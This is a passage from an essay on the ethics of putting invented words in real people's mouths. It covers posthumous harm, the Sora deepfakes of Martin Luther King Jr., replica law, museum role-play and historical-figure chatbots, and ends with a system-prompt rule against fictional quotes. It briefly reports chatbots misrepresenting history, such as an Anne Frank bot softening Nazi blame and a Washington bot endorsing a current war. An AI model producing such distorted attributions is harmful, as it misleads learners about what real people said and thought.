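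The company can avoid much of the problem by letting users ask to be persuaded. It could offer Marcus to ten million smokers without deciding for any of them that they ought to quit. It would still have to decide which requests to refuse, but it would choose far fewer goals for other people.

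## What is owed to the person whose voice is used

An invented speech can wrong its audience by misleading or manipulating them, and it can also wrong the person whose voice it uses. Marcus Aurelius, for example, never agreed to give the lecture that the smoker asked for. Either wrong can occur without the other. If the charity passed off the fictional Nurse Brown as a real nurse, it would deceive its readers without misusing any real nurse's name. If everyone understands the label on the poster, the charity has deceived nobody, but it has still made Nightingale recommend a vaccine she never heard of.

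### When the speech is flattering

The wrong is easiest to see when the person is alive. Suppose Dr Shah, a respected infection specialist, favours vaccinating hospital staff but stays out of campaigns because many of her patients distrust them. A charity publishes an unlabelled speech in her voice. The speech is warm, sensible and medically correct, and her colleagues admire it.

Dr Shah still has a complaint. She had decided not to speak, and the charity overruled her. Her patients will hold her to the speech, and if she disowns it, people may think she opposes vaccination. In Goffman's terms, the charity has made her look like the principal of words she never adopted.

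A clear label would remove most of the problem, because nobody would hold her to words the charity admits it wrote. She might still resent the use of her face and reputation in a campaign she had avoided, but she can say so in public and tell the charity to stop, which Nightingale cannot do.

### Whether anyone can harm the dead

In a 1984 article quoted in Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her*, the philosopher George Pitcher asked, "How is it possible for so much dust to be wronged?" He answered that we can think of a dead person either as she is now or as she was in life, and that the victim of a posthumous wrong is the living person she used to be. Joel Feinberg defended the same view that year.

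*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) sets out a three-step argument that events after a person's death can harm that person. First, people can suffer harms they never feel. A man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out. Second, a common explanation is that the harm lies in the frustration of his desire for loyal friends. Third, people also have desires about what happens after they die, such as how others will bury or remember them. If somebody frustrates those desires, the person who held them was worse off than she knew.

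Critics reply that the betrayed man at least exists while his friends are laughing at him. Ernest Partridge, whom *The interests of the dead* quotes, thought that duties to the dead led to an absurdity: "We owe X to P, and there is no P". It is also hard to say when the harm occurs. After death there is nobody to suffer it, but if it occurs before death, a leaflet printed this year seems to change what happened in the nineteenth century.

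Feinberg once suggested that a person's interests outlive her, like the debts of an estate, and that posthumous events harm the interests themselves. He gave this up because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". His later answer, like Pitcher's, places the harm in the person's lifetime. Heathwood illustrates it with a smoker named Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette but smokes one more five years later. The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, without causing anything to happen in the past. In the same way, a false quotation could make it true that Nightingale's wish for an accurate reputation was going to fail.

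That seems a good answer to the worry about changing the past, but another objection is harder to answer. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants to at fifty, staying at home does him no harm. The dead no longer want anything either, so the objection is that ignoring their past wishes does them no harm. Defenders of posthumous harm reply that the son changed his mind and the dead did not, but Heathwood points out that we could ignore the boy's wish even if he had lost it through a blow to the head. He concludes that it is difficult to know whether posthumous harm is real.

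### What each side implies for an invented speech

On Pitcher and Feinberg's view, the leaflet harms Nightingale only if she cared about being known for her own opinions. If she did, it harms her however much readers admire her for it. *Speaking of the Dead*, a paper that defends their view, accepts that slander cannot harm someone who never cared about her reputation. But it suggests, following Kant, that an unflattering lie might still wrong her, because it fails to respect her as a moral agent. A flattering lie arguably fails to respect her too, since it replaces her judgement with somebody else's.

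*Speaking of the Dead* also argues that this claim to respect does not fade with time. If the victim is the person as she was when alive, it makes no difference how long ago she lived, so Marcus Aurelius has the same standing as someone who died last winter. However, few people care much what strangers will think of them in the distant future.

The charity can use this theory too. If frustrating a dead person's desires harms her, satisfying them should benefit her. Nightingale wanted hospitals to do the sick no harm, so a leaflet that reduced infections would give her something she wanted. But a leaflet in the charity's own name could do the same without the risk of frustrating any wish she had to be quoted accurately.

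If the sceptics are right, nothing the charity prints can harm Nightingale. The charity might still wrong her, since Heathwood notes that an act could break a promise to a dead person, or violate their rights, without harming them. A more thorough sceptic will count only the effects on the living, such as distressed relatives and misled readers. Those effects are enough to condemn the leaflet, but on this view nobody can object to the labelled campaign on Nightingale's behalf.

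### What a person can reasonably claim

People have a strong claim to control what others believe they said, and a much weaker one to control what others say about them. A biographer can criticise Nightingale and a comedian can mock her without making anyone think the words were hers. The stronger claim counts against the unlabelled post and the invented quotation but not against parody. It counts partly against the labelled campaign, because readers know that she didn't say the words but may believe she would have agreed with them.

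Even someone who doubts that the dead can be harmed has some reason to respect this claim after the person dies. *Speaking of the Dead* accepts that living people may dread what others will say about them once they can no longer answer, and that a general practice of protecting the reputations of the dead would reassure them. Dr Shah could reasonably want to know that the charity won't start writing speeches for her once she dies.

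Some people state their wishes while they are alive. The singer Dolly Parton said in 2023, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do." She died on 25 August 2026, and two weeks later Novak (2026), in *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop*, reported that AI-generated images, videos and songs were circulating among the tributes. Suppose someone made an affectionate AI Parton to encourage children to read, a cause she supported for decades. This would serve her cause by a method she had hoped nobody would use. Her wish should settle the matter unless something very serious outweighs it, because her refusal would mean little if any good cause could override it.

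Consent can also cover less than it seems to. When Nightingale recorded a message for old soldiers, she agreed to one appeal in her own words. Most revered figures left no instructions about being imitated. Because they didn't refuse, a writer may still compose an honestly labelled speech in their voice, but a false attribution would need permission they never gave.

The public has its own interest in an accurate record, whether or not the dead can be harmed. *Speaking of the Dead* gives the example of Peter Shaffer's 1979 play *Amadeus*, which turned the composer Antonio Salieri into Mozart's jealous murderer. People outside Salieri's family are also entitled to object. Kant thought that anybody could defend a dead person's good name, and the Richard III Society has done this since 1924 for Richard, who died in 1485. A flattering falsehood damages the record too, as Chief Seattle's invented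 environmentalism did. A family cannot give permission for such damage, because it harms everyone who relies on the record.

### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI released its video app Sora 2 at the end of September 2025. Living users could decide whether others made videos of them, but the app let people make videos of many dead public figures without anyone's consent. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes realistic fakes of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes. The videos spread widely within three weeks of the app's release.

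OpenAI at first defended its policy by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. It told Axios that representatives of the "recently deceased" could ask it to block a likeness. King had been dead for 57 years, and Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not explain what counted as recent.

Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice replied, "I concur concerning my father. Please stop." She later wrote that many of the depictions "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). She also argued that her father had never held elected office and that his image was not in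 the public domain.

On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate said in a joint statement that OpenAI had paused videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The statement, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, mentioned free speech again but concluded that public figures or their families should have the final say over their likenesses. Representatives and estates could now ask OpenAI to block a likeness, with no mention of how recently the person had died.

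Other historical figures were still available on the app three weeks later, according to UNC School of Law's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). AP (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers, but only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union. In March 2026 the company announced that it would shut Sora down. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for access through other developers' software.

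The estate had complained about disrespect, but the principle in the joint statement was control, which covers far more than disrespectful videos. Suppose a health charity had used Sora to make a dignified video in which King urges viewers to get a flu vaccination. Nobody would have called it foolishness, but the block would have stopped it too. If the video had no label, blocking it would have been right, because King never gave that advice.

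### Families as owners and as witnesses

Family control stops abuse quickly and gives the decision to people who often knew the dead person best, but it can permit too much. In 2018 King's estate let the truck maker Ram use part of one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement. Elsewhere in the same sermon, King had criticised advertisers for telling people which car to drive to impress their neighbours. The King Center, which Bernice King runs, said it had not approved the advertisement. If an estate can license King's real words for a purpose he criticised, it can do the same with invented ones.

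It can also forbid too much. OpenAI's principle covers living public figures, some of whom can punish a company that displeases them. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, worries that pressure from politicians could leave some image generators mocking only one party and others refusing to show real people at all. The heirs of a dead statesman could also block a satire or a critical documentary. A person's claim to control what others believe he said does not justify such a veto, because viewers of a recognisable satire don't believe he said it.

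Protection also depends on having someone to ask for it. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* objects that celebrities and estates had to opt out but had no formal process for doing so. King has an estate with lawyers who can ask for protection, but Marcus Aurelius and most of the ordinary dead have no one to ask for them. Anyone can make an AI version of one of the American founders.

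It would be better to treat relatives as witnesses to what the dead person wanted. When Zelda Williams wrote of the AI videos that "it's NOT what he'd want", she was giving evidence about her father's wishes. A daughter's evidence deserves much more weight than the opinion of a company that has bought the rights, though a clear statement by the person should outweigh both. On this view, a family's approval can make a labelled speech more acceptable, since it suggests the person would not have minded, but a false attribution is still dishonest even if the family approves.

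### Parents who lend a child's voice

On 14 February 2024, six years after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, gun-control campaigners launched the Shotline. The website let people send members of Congress phone messages in the AI-generated voices of six victims of gun violence, including children who died in school shootings. Relatives had agreed to the use of the voices. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died at Parkland aged 17, helped create the campaign.

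Oliver's message itself told listeners that his parents had used AI to re-create his voice, so nobody who heard the whole message could think he had recorded it. His parents were also campaigning about their own loss, whereas the charity has no such connection with Nightingale.

A message like this still mixes different kinds of claims. Parents can vouch for how their child died, but a ten-year-old is unlikely to have had an opinion about firearms law, so the demand for new legislation comes from the parents. Another father who lost a daughter in the same attack might want armed guards in schools and use her voice to ask for them. Both families would have consented, and neither message would show what the children thought. A member of Congress should therefore treat each message as an appeal from a bereaved parent, which is a good reason to listen to it.

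Participants in Lu and Chu's experiment found videos of dead victims disrespectful, though they might have reacted differently if they had known that the families approved. The families' approval removes one objection, that a stranger is exploiting someone else's grief.

### The law on digital replicas

American law on replicas of the dead mostly concerns who owns the likeness. California has long restricted the use of a dead person's name, voice or image in advertising and merchandise. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) added a rule for digital replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes one without the rights holder's consent owes $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is higher. The protection lasts for 70 years after death.

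The right is property, which people can sell or leave in a will. If the dead person did neither, it passes to close relatives, and those who together hold more than half of it decide. A widow with two children holds half and each child holds a quarter, so she needs the agreement of one child, and the children cannot approve anything without her. The statute does not require the holders to consider what the dead person would have wanted.

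A replica needs no consent when its use is:

- part of a news, public affairs or sports broadcast or account
- for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody
- a documentary, historical or biographical portrayal, even a partly fictional one, unless its makers intend it to pass as an authentic recording and it does
- fleeting or incidental
- in an advertisement for any of these

Under another clause, using a name, voice or likeness in connection with a political campaign requires no consent. Read literally, the clause would let a candidate use a replica of a dead president.

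Nightingale died in 1910, so the charity would not be liable under this statute. California's law would protect King's likeness until 2038 if it applied to him. An invented quotation attributed to a nurse who died in 1990 would not be a digital replica, because the definition covers only voices and visual likenesses. The older rule does protect names in advertising, but a court would have to decide whether a vaccination leaflet advertised a service.

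The rules for living performers are stricter about what the person agreed to. Under another California law of 2024, a contract for an actor's digital replica must contain a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, and the actor must have professional representation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills Into Law*. This is a sensible standard for consent in general. An actor who lets a studio use her voice in a film has not agreed to recommend vaccines, and that should still hold if she dies after signing the contract.

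Other states have different rules, and some protect a likeness for up to a hundred years after death. Estates have begun to use these rights against AI companies. In November 2026, Elvis Presley's estate and music rights holders sued the music generator Suno in California over copyright and the use of Presley's name, image and likeness (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

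A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give every individual a right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced it on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026). The bill includes exclusions for libraries, archives and educational institutions, and a procedure for removing replicas from online platforms. People can object if they think a platform has wrongly removed their work, but Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that a knowingly false objection could cost them $25,000 or more. That penalty would deter false objections, but it might also discourage a satirist from objecting if they are unsure whether a joke qualifies for an exclusion.

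The First Amendment limits how far any such law can go. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that speech doesn't lose its protection merely because it is false, and a federal judge has struck down a California law on election deepfakes. OpenAI could block videos of King without raising this problem, because the amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

Defamation law offers little help, since it seldom recognises injuries to the dead. The legal scholar Don Herzog wants to change this (see Williams's 2018 review of his book). His reform would probably still not cover a speech that makes Nightingale look wise and kind, because defamation requires damage to a reputation. Labelling laws aside, a chatbot that writes a recommendation in her style, without a voice or a face, falls outside both California's definition of a digital replica and the right proposed in the NO FAKES Act.

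## Historical reenactment and teaching

Few people object when a costumed actor answers tourists' questions as Thomas Jefferson, although Jefferson never agreed to it. Museums call this first-person interpretation because the interpreter speaks as "I" and stays in character, usually as if living in a particular year. Teachers do something similar when they ask pupils to write or speak as a historical figure, as Greek and Roman teachers did. People accept these inventions but would object to the unlabelled Nightingale post, which raises the question of what museums and teachers do differently.

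### Keeping Jefferson in his own century

Colonial Williamsburg, an open-air history museum in Virginia, has had an actor playing Jefferson since 1993, when Bill Barker took the part. Kurt Smith joined him in 2016 as a younger Jefferson. WYDaily's *Inside Colonial Williamsburg* (2018) reports that Smith studied in the library for six months before appearing in costume. He calculated that reading all of Jefferson's roughly 70,000 papers, at five minutes each and forty hours a week, would take nearly three years. Barker told Parkhurst, in *Hello, Mr. Jefferson*, that he speaks from letters, public papers and eyewitness accounts because it "keeps me non-political and honest".

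Jefferson's papers don't cover every question visitors ask. When Barker asked Smith how he would reply to one visitor, Smith began to give Barker's own answer. Barker stopped him and asked how Smith thought Jefferson would answer. Visitors therefore hear an actor's informed judgement, and two actors playing him at the same museum may disagree.

In *Bill Barker on portraying Thomas Jefferson*, a 2005 Colonial Williamsburg interview, Barker said he tries to stay within Jefferson's world and avoid "presentism", the habit of reading today's assumptions into the past. This is easier than it sounds when visitors ask the most awkward questions, such as how Jefferson could write about natural rights and own slaves, or whether he was an atheist, because Jefferson's contemporaries accused him of the same things.

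An interpreter who followed this rule could not have delivered the charity's speech. Someone playing the Nightingale of 1882 could recommend chlorinated soda, but would have to act puzzled if visitors asked about influenza vaccines.

Interpreters don't always keep to the rule. Barker also said in 2005 that they can talk about present events "from the past", and he told WYDaily that he sometimes watches the news and thinks, "Oh, I know what Jefferson would say about this." He is still guessing, though after thirty years with the letters he may guess better than most people.

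### Stepping out of the role

An interpreter who never leaves the role cannot explain the evidence for it. Museum magazine's *At The Colonial Williamsburg Foundation the Play’s the Thing* (2023) describes how the museum handles this problem in *Intersections 1781*, a twenty-minute play. A British lieutenant persuades Mingo, an enslaved man, to join the navy in exchange for his freedom, then uses him to re-enslave Samuel, a free Black man. Mingo and Samuel were real people, but historians know little about them beyond their names. The audience can't see the script's footnotes to the sources, so visitors might easily suppose the museum invented both men.

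The play's narrator therefore steps outside her eighteenth-century setting several times to explain what the records contain. At the end she tells the audience that Samuel does not appear in the records again. The museum also suggests giving visitors a list of primary sources or a QR code linking to one.

The International Museum Theatre Alliance's *Recommended Best Practices for Museum Theatre* (2012) sets similar standards for the profession. Publicity should make clear that a programme is theatre, experts should review its content, and writers should put citations in the script. Museums should offer background material and give audiences a way to ask questions after the performance.

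Jamar Jones, who plays enslaved people at the same museum, shows how much an interpreter may have to infer. In Colonial Williamsburg's *Telling Their Stories*, he discusses a carpenter who received 25 lashes and a brand on the hand in 1772 after being accused of stealing a sheep. The punishment is on record, but Jones inferred that the man's spirit was broken. He also plays a waiter named Wentworth at a coffeehouse, although the real Wentworth worked there a few years later, when it had become a tavern. To teach visitors, Jones focuses on Wentworth's origins on a nearby plantation and his longing to rejoin his family. Visitors who only meet Wentworth in the street may not know about the change of dates, which is explained in the essay.

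Some historic sites avoid these problems by banning the practice. Under the National Park Service's *Living History Program Guidelines* for the Civil War battlefield at Manassas, volunteers in period clothing must speak in the third person and may not portray actual individuals. *Living History Policies and Guidelines* (Munson and Munson, 2014; revised by staff in 2022) is nearly as strict for Cabrillo National Monument in San Diego. Volunteers there may not use the first person or play nationally significant figures, and they need approval to play any other real person. They should also consider whether the people they portray would recognise the depiction and be happy with it.

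Munson and Munson's reasons are mainly practical. First-person interpretation is difficult and can intimidate visitors. A scholar may start an argument, and it can be "disastrous" if a descendant challenges the performance. They tell volunteers not to be afraid to say they don't know an answer. Colonial Williamsburg's *A Celebration 250 Years in the Making* quotes a similar worry about portraying famous figures, that questions from the audience will "break the vision" unless the interpreter is a learned historian.

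When a volunteer reenactor falls silent, visitors learn that they have reached the limit of what the performer knows. A language model rarely falls silent, because it can produce a fluent answer to almost anything. This makes its performance smoother but less trustworthy, since it can keep answering past the limits of its knowledge without anyone noticing.

### What role-play teaches

Pupils who write as historical figures make some of the same mistakes as the charity. *'I Saw Angry People and Broken Statues'* (de Leur, van Boxtel and Wilschut, 2017) compared pupils who imagined themselves in the past with others who described a historical person in the third person. The subject was the Dutch Iconoclasm of 1566, when Protestant crowds smashed statues in churches. A conference paper on the study, *"What I saw" and "What he saw"* (van Boxtel, de Leur and Wilschut, 2017), gives the results for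 254 secondary-school pupils.

Both tasks led pupils to include concrete details and emotions. But those who wrote as "I" made more moral judgements about the past and showed more presentism than those who wrote in the third person. Pupils who were not asked to empathise included a wider range of perspectives than either group.

This suggests that writing as someone is a poor way to find out what that person thought, because the writer's own opinions slip in. It can still be a good exercise if the teacher has pupils look for where this happened. A pupil who has made Nightingale recommend a flu vaccine can look for the sentence she could not have written, and may learn more from finding it than from a correct summary of her life. However, the Dutch pupils were not imitating a revered figure, and pupils who had studied Nightingale's letters first might do better.

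University teachers have studied role-play mostly through Reacting to the Past, a method in which students take roles in elaborate historical games. Olwell and Stevens summarise earlier assessments, which found that students participated more in discussion, improved in public speaking and critical thinking, and developed more empathy and a better sense that events could have turned out differently. In *Impact of Reacting to the Past and Effect of Role*, Bledsoe and Richardson (2022) surveyed students before and after a game and compared them with students in similar classes that did not use one. They asked about academic confidence, perspective taking, engagement and perceived learning, and examined whether these depended on the role a student had played. *Rewriting the Rules* also used student surveys to compare role-playing games with lectures in an undergraduate history course.

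Students' perceived learning can differ from what they have learned. A student who enjoyed playing Nightingale may feel that they understand her and still believe that she always accepted germ theory. To measure what students actually learned, a researcher would have to test their beliefs about the person before and after the game and check the answers against the sources.

### Survivors who answer and chatbots that invent

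Holocaust museums let visitors question absent survivors without making up any of the answers. In Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, survivors spend several days on camera answering hundreds of questions about their lives. When a visitor asks a question, software plays the recorded answer that seems to fit best. If it finds no suitable answer, it can play a clip in which the survivor asks for a different question.

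The software can still mislead by choosing the wrong clip. If a visitor asked whether a survivor had forgiven the guards and the software played a "yes" from an answer about a sister, the survivor's real words would give a false answer. But the survivors agreed to take part and chose their own words, and the software can't give them opinions about events after the recording.

Chatbots that play historical figures in schools have no such limit. In January 2025 the German historian Henrik Schönemann tried out an Anne Frank chatbot on SchoolAI, an education platform, and found that it tended to avoid blaming the Nazis for her death. Frank's diary ends three days before her arrest, so the chatbot had no account by her of her imprisonment to draw on. The model probably answered in the gentle, conciliatory manner that developers train into systems for children. This manner distorted the history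 pupils were supposed to learn, though it may be suitable for a tutor.

### John Adams and a modern slogan

In summer 2025 the White House opened the Founders Museum in a government building next door, in partnership with PragerU. PragerU is a conservative nonprofit that makes short educational videos and, despite its name, is not a university. According to an NPR report published by GBH, the exhibition has 82 paintings, including portraits of the 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence. More than 40 AI-generated videos animate figures from the period. The White House posted one of them, *John Adams* (2025), online on 26 June.

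One PragerU video has Adams say, "Facts do not care about your feelings", a phrase associated with Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator who presents videos for PragerU. 404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers* quotes the ending as "our feelings".

The line resembles something Adams said. Defending British soldiers after the Boston Massacre of 1770, he told the jury that "Facts are stubborn things", and that nobody's wishes or passions could alter them. PragerU's version is a fair paraphrase, and perhaps easier for a child to follow. But Adams's own sentence is short, famous and clear enough. By replacing it with Shapiro's, PragerU made a founder appear to endorse a present-day political slogan, and viewers who don't recognise the slogan may repeat it as a quotation from Adams.

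PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, told NPR that White House experts and PragerU scholars had made the videos together, using widely cited historical sources. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association told NPR he was concerned that viewers can't always tell a figure's real words from a scriptwriter's. In response to concerns about the sourcing, Streit described the portrayals as "careful interpretations" based on letters, speeches and other writings of the time. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't help viewers tell which words are real. Colonial Williamsburg's scripts are interpretations too, but its narrator tells the audience where the evidence stops.

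404 Media reports that the exhibition's QR codes lead visitors to the videos. The designers could have used the same codes to link each line to its source. The card at the end of each video names PragerU and the White House, so a viewer who reads it can tell who is responsible for the speech, but not which sentences Adams wrote.

A script can also misrepresent someone without saying anything false, by making her milder than she was. Karin Wulf, a historian at Brown University, told NPR that the video of the writer Mercy Otis Warren has her make bland remarks about patriotism and liberty. The real Warren sharply criticised the Constitution's framers, and in 1787 compared America to a "restless, vigorous, luxurious youth" freed too early from a parent's authority.

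PragerU has since sent its AI-generated founders on tour by truck. 404 Media's *I Visited the ‘Freedom Truck’ to Meet PragerU’s AI Slop Founders* describes an AI-generated Washington on a floor-to-ceiling screen in a truck parked at a South Carolina school. An employee said that six such trucks would visit the 48 contiguous states. In the experiment with Einstein and Curie, adults who read a first-person account remembered more of it than those who watched a deepfake, so a printed page of Warren's own words might teach children more than an animated founder, even if the animation may hold their attention.

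### George Washington on Israel and Iran

In October 2025, the radio host Glenn Beck announced "George AI", a chatbot modelled on George Washington that gives opinions about current affairs. It is part of The Torch, an online library of Beck's historical collection. According to Deseret News (2025), Beck said the chatbot would rely only on the words of Washington and the other founders, the books they would have read and the sermons they would have heard. For that reason, he said, it would not make false claims as other language models do. Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* quotes him promising "first source truth".

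Restricting the sources does not make the answers Washington's. He must have heard many sermons he disagreed with, and Hamilton and Jefferson, two other founders, quarrelled over the national bank, the French Revolution and much else. When a chatbot draws on all this material and answers as "I", somebody or something has to decide which of these opinions to attribute to Washington. The model also has to write new sentences about a world the documents don't cover, and it can get them wrong even if every document is genuine.

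Beck's preview interview shows how this can happen. In Mediaite's *Glenn Beck Posts Utterly Bizarre Sit-Down Interview With George Washington AI Bot*, George begins by telling Beck that the greatest danger to the republic "lies not in foreign arms or political faction". Beck interrupts to ask for simpler, more modern language, and George answers that America's biggest problem is "all moral". Washington did think religion and morality were indispensable to good government. But George had dismissed faction before Beck asked for a simpler answer, and Washington's Farewell Address of 1796 warned at length against party spirit, calling it the "worst enemy" of popular governments.

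The address also contains Washington's advice to "steer clear of permanent alliances with any portion of the foreign world". Rabey (2026) reports in *Founding Fathers change their minds, lose their fingers in AI videos* that George nevertheless approves of America's alliance with Israel and of the two countries' war against Iran. Rabey links to a New York Times Magazine article of August 2026 on podcasters and AI founders.

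Beck could reply that Washington allowed temporary alliances in "extraordinary emergencies", and that the United States has no mutual defence treaty with Israel. A historian could make that argument in an essay, where readers could weigh it against the same address's warning about passionate attachments to other nations. Another historian could use the same text to argue that Washington would have opposed the war. Because the documents allow both conclusions, George's answer depends on the model or on choices made by Beck's team, but listeners hear it as Washington's verdict.

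Beck says that George always provides its sources, which is better than providing none. A listener who followed them to the Farewell Address would at least find the warning about alliances. But no source can show that Washington would have favoured a war in the twenty-first century.

The historian John G. Marks notes that Americans have quoted Washington selectively for more than two centuries. Both sides in the fight over slavery did so, since he enslaved many people but also arranged for a large number to be freed. Marks thinks Beck is now pretending to let Washington speak without an interpreter. Someone on Bluesky responded with a parody in which an AI Washington tells Beck to bring slavery back. Both versions were invented, but the parody was meant to make people less willing to take political advice from an imitation of Washington.

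### Nixon's moon disaster speech

In July 1969, as Apollo 11 flew to the moon, William Safire drafted a speech for President Richard Nixon to give if Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin could not return. Half a century later, Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a video in which Nixon appears to deliver it. Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech and an Information Ecosystem* explains that one company used an actor's reading and recordings of Nixon to synthesise the voice, and another transferred the facial movements for the speech onto a realistic reconstruction of Nixon. The work took more than six months.

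Safire's text is real, so the video is more faithful to the record than the charity's speech. But it is also more dramatically false, because the astronauts came home. Nixon also never committed himself to the words by delivering them. A clip shown without explanation could badly mislead someone who knew little about Apollo 11.

Panetta and Burgund wanted people to see how convincing such a fake could be. They documented how they made it and worked with the magazine on a film in which experts on AI, law and human rights discuss the dangers. The lesson depends on viewers finding out that they should not have believed the fake Nixon, so they don't have to trust him to learn from it.

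### Conditions for an acceptable performance

These cases suggest four conditions for speaking as a real person: the audience should be able to see that it is a performance, check the sources, and ask someone questions, and the performer should teach them about the person without using that person to settle a current dispute. Each condition is reasonable but needs some adjustment.

Visitors to the Founders Museum know that Adams was never filmed, but they can still mistake a scriptwriter's sentence for his. It is therefore not enough to show them that they are watching a performance. When a survivor's recorded answers are genuine, visitors mainly need to know that software selected which one to play.

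In a PragerU cartoon for children, the abolitionist Frederick Douglass tells two time travellers that the founders made a compromise over slavery "to achieve something great". When asked why the southern states are taking so long to do what is right, he replies that "Great streams are not easily turned from channels worn deep" over the ages. In WBUR's *Inside PragerU's conservative push into American classrooms*, Jill Simonian of PragerU says the writers quoted directly from Douglass's speeches of 1852 and 1860, a claim that can be checked against the speeches.

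The line about streams does come from the 1852 speech, but Douglass meant that there was hope for America because it was still young, and older nations were hard to change. The cartoon uses the line to excuse delay. Adam Laats, a historian of education, told WBUR that Douglass did criticise fellow abolitionists for attacking the Constitution, but that the video twists this into a position he never held. A reader who looked up the quotation would find it, but would have to read the surrounding sentences to discover the problem.

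Samuel's scene at Williamsburg has far less documentary support, but it is more honest because the narrator admits how little anyone knows about Samuel. Telling the audience which parts of a speech come from sources matters more than having good sources.

Visitors need to be able to question someone who is speaking out of character. George AI takes questions, but its answers come from the same invented Washington whose opinions are in doubt. Even Barker might not meet a strict version of this requirement, since he said in 2005 that he broke character only on special occasions, such as events for donors. He has more recently done so in public. At a Monticello event, he and Jones answered questions as Jefferson and his enslaved manservant Jupiter, then stepped out of character to discuss the difficulties of playing them. The Nixon video can't take questions, but the experts in the accompanying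 film provide some of the same out-of-character discussion.

The "no present dispute" condition would rule out some harmless performances. Easton Courier (2023) describes a costumed Jefferson whose audience asked about citizens who don't vote and a government in the power of a wealthy few. He told them to "Speak out!", and the writer imagined everybody mentally composing letters to Congress "as directed by Thomas Jefferson". The performer borrowed Jefferson's authority on a current question, but he urged people to take part without telling them which side to take. If he had asked them to support a particular tax bill, he would have been doing what Beck's George does.

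A performance does not have to teach anything about the person it portrays. The Nixon video, for example, is about deepfakes. The parody of George AI was a deliberate intervention in a current dispute, but it gave nobody a reason to trust Washington's supposed opinion. A better requirement is that performers not ask people to accept a conclusion about the present because a revered figure seems to hold it.

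A teacher can meet all of these conditions with the Nightingale speech by reading it aloud, showing the class what Nightingale wrote in 1859 and 1882, and asking which lines she could have said. But if the teacher skips the discussion and hands out vaccination consent forms while the pupils are still moved by the speech, it will not be enough that they know a computer wrote it.

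## Rules for AI systems

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes a rule about invented quotations in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), Claude "avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". The charity's leaflet fits that description almost perfectly, but it is much less clear how the rule applies to the classroom speech.

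### How the rule developed

Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects the prompts for several older models on one page, so readers can see when the rule was added. The text-only prompt for the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 does not contain it, and lists role-play and creative writing among the things Claude is happy to help with. The rule appears in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and covers "real public people or offices". In the Claude 4 prompts of May 2025, Anthropic changed the phrase to "real public figures". Since then, the wording has not covered an invented statement by a health ministry unless the statement is attributed to the minister by name.

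In a later edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which includes the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, the rule is still a separate sentence after one about creative writing. Anthropic had joined the two sentences with "and" by 1 September, in its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The joined version is also in the Opus 4.8 prompt and in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), both dated 9 November 2026. Neither prompt is for Anthropic's newest models, which the same documents list as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

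None of these prompts explains the rule. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. If this is right, earlier versions of Claude may have readily invented quotations.

The rule does not cover every use of Claude. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published text is one version of the core prompt, for some chats with web search turned off, and that updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build on the model. If the charity hired a firm to make a poster generator with the API, Claude would write the posters without this instruction unless the firm added it, though the firm would still be bound by Anthropic's usage policies.

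### What the words cover

"Persuasive" could describe the text or how someone uses it. The sample speech ends by urging vaccination, so the text is persuasive even when a teacher reads it aloud to discuss its mistakes. The word also applies outside politics, and the rule has no exception for good causes, such as persuading nurses to get vaccinated.

Whether the rule covers the charity's labelled campaign depends on how "attributes" is read. If the poster names the charity as the writer, one can argue that it attributes the words to the charity and only presents them in Nightingale's voice. On a broader reading, any first-person statement under her name is an attribution. The word "fictional" slightly favours the broader reading, since people tend to use it instead of "fabricated" for quotations nobody is meant to believe, though Anthropic may just have chosen it as a milder word.

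Some readers took the whole speech Webster wrote in Adams's voice for Adams's own words. Leaving out quotation marks therefore does little to protect readers, even if a whole speech without them is arguably not a quote in the way a sentence inside them obviously is.

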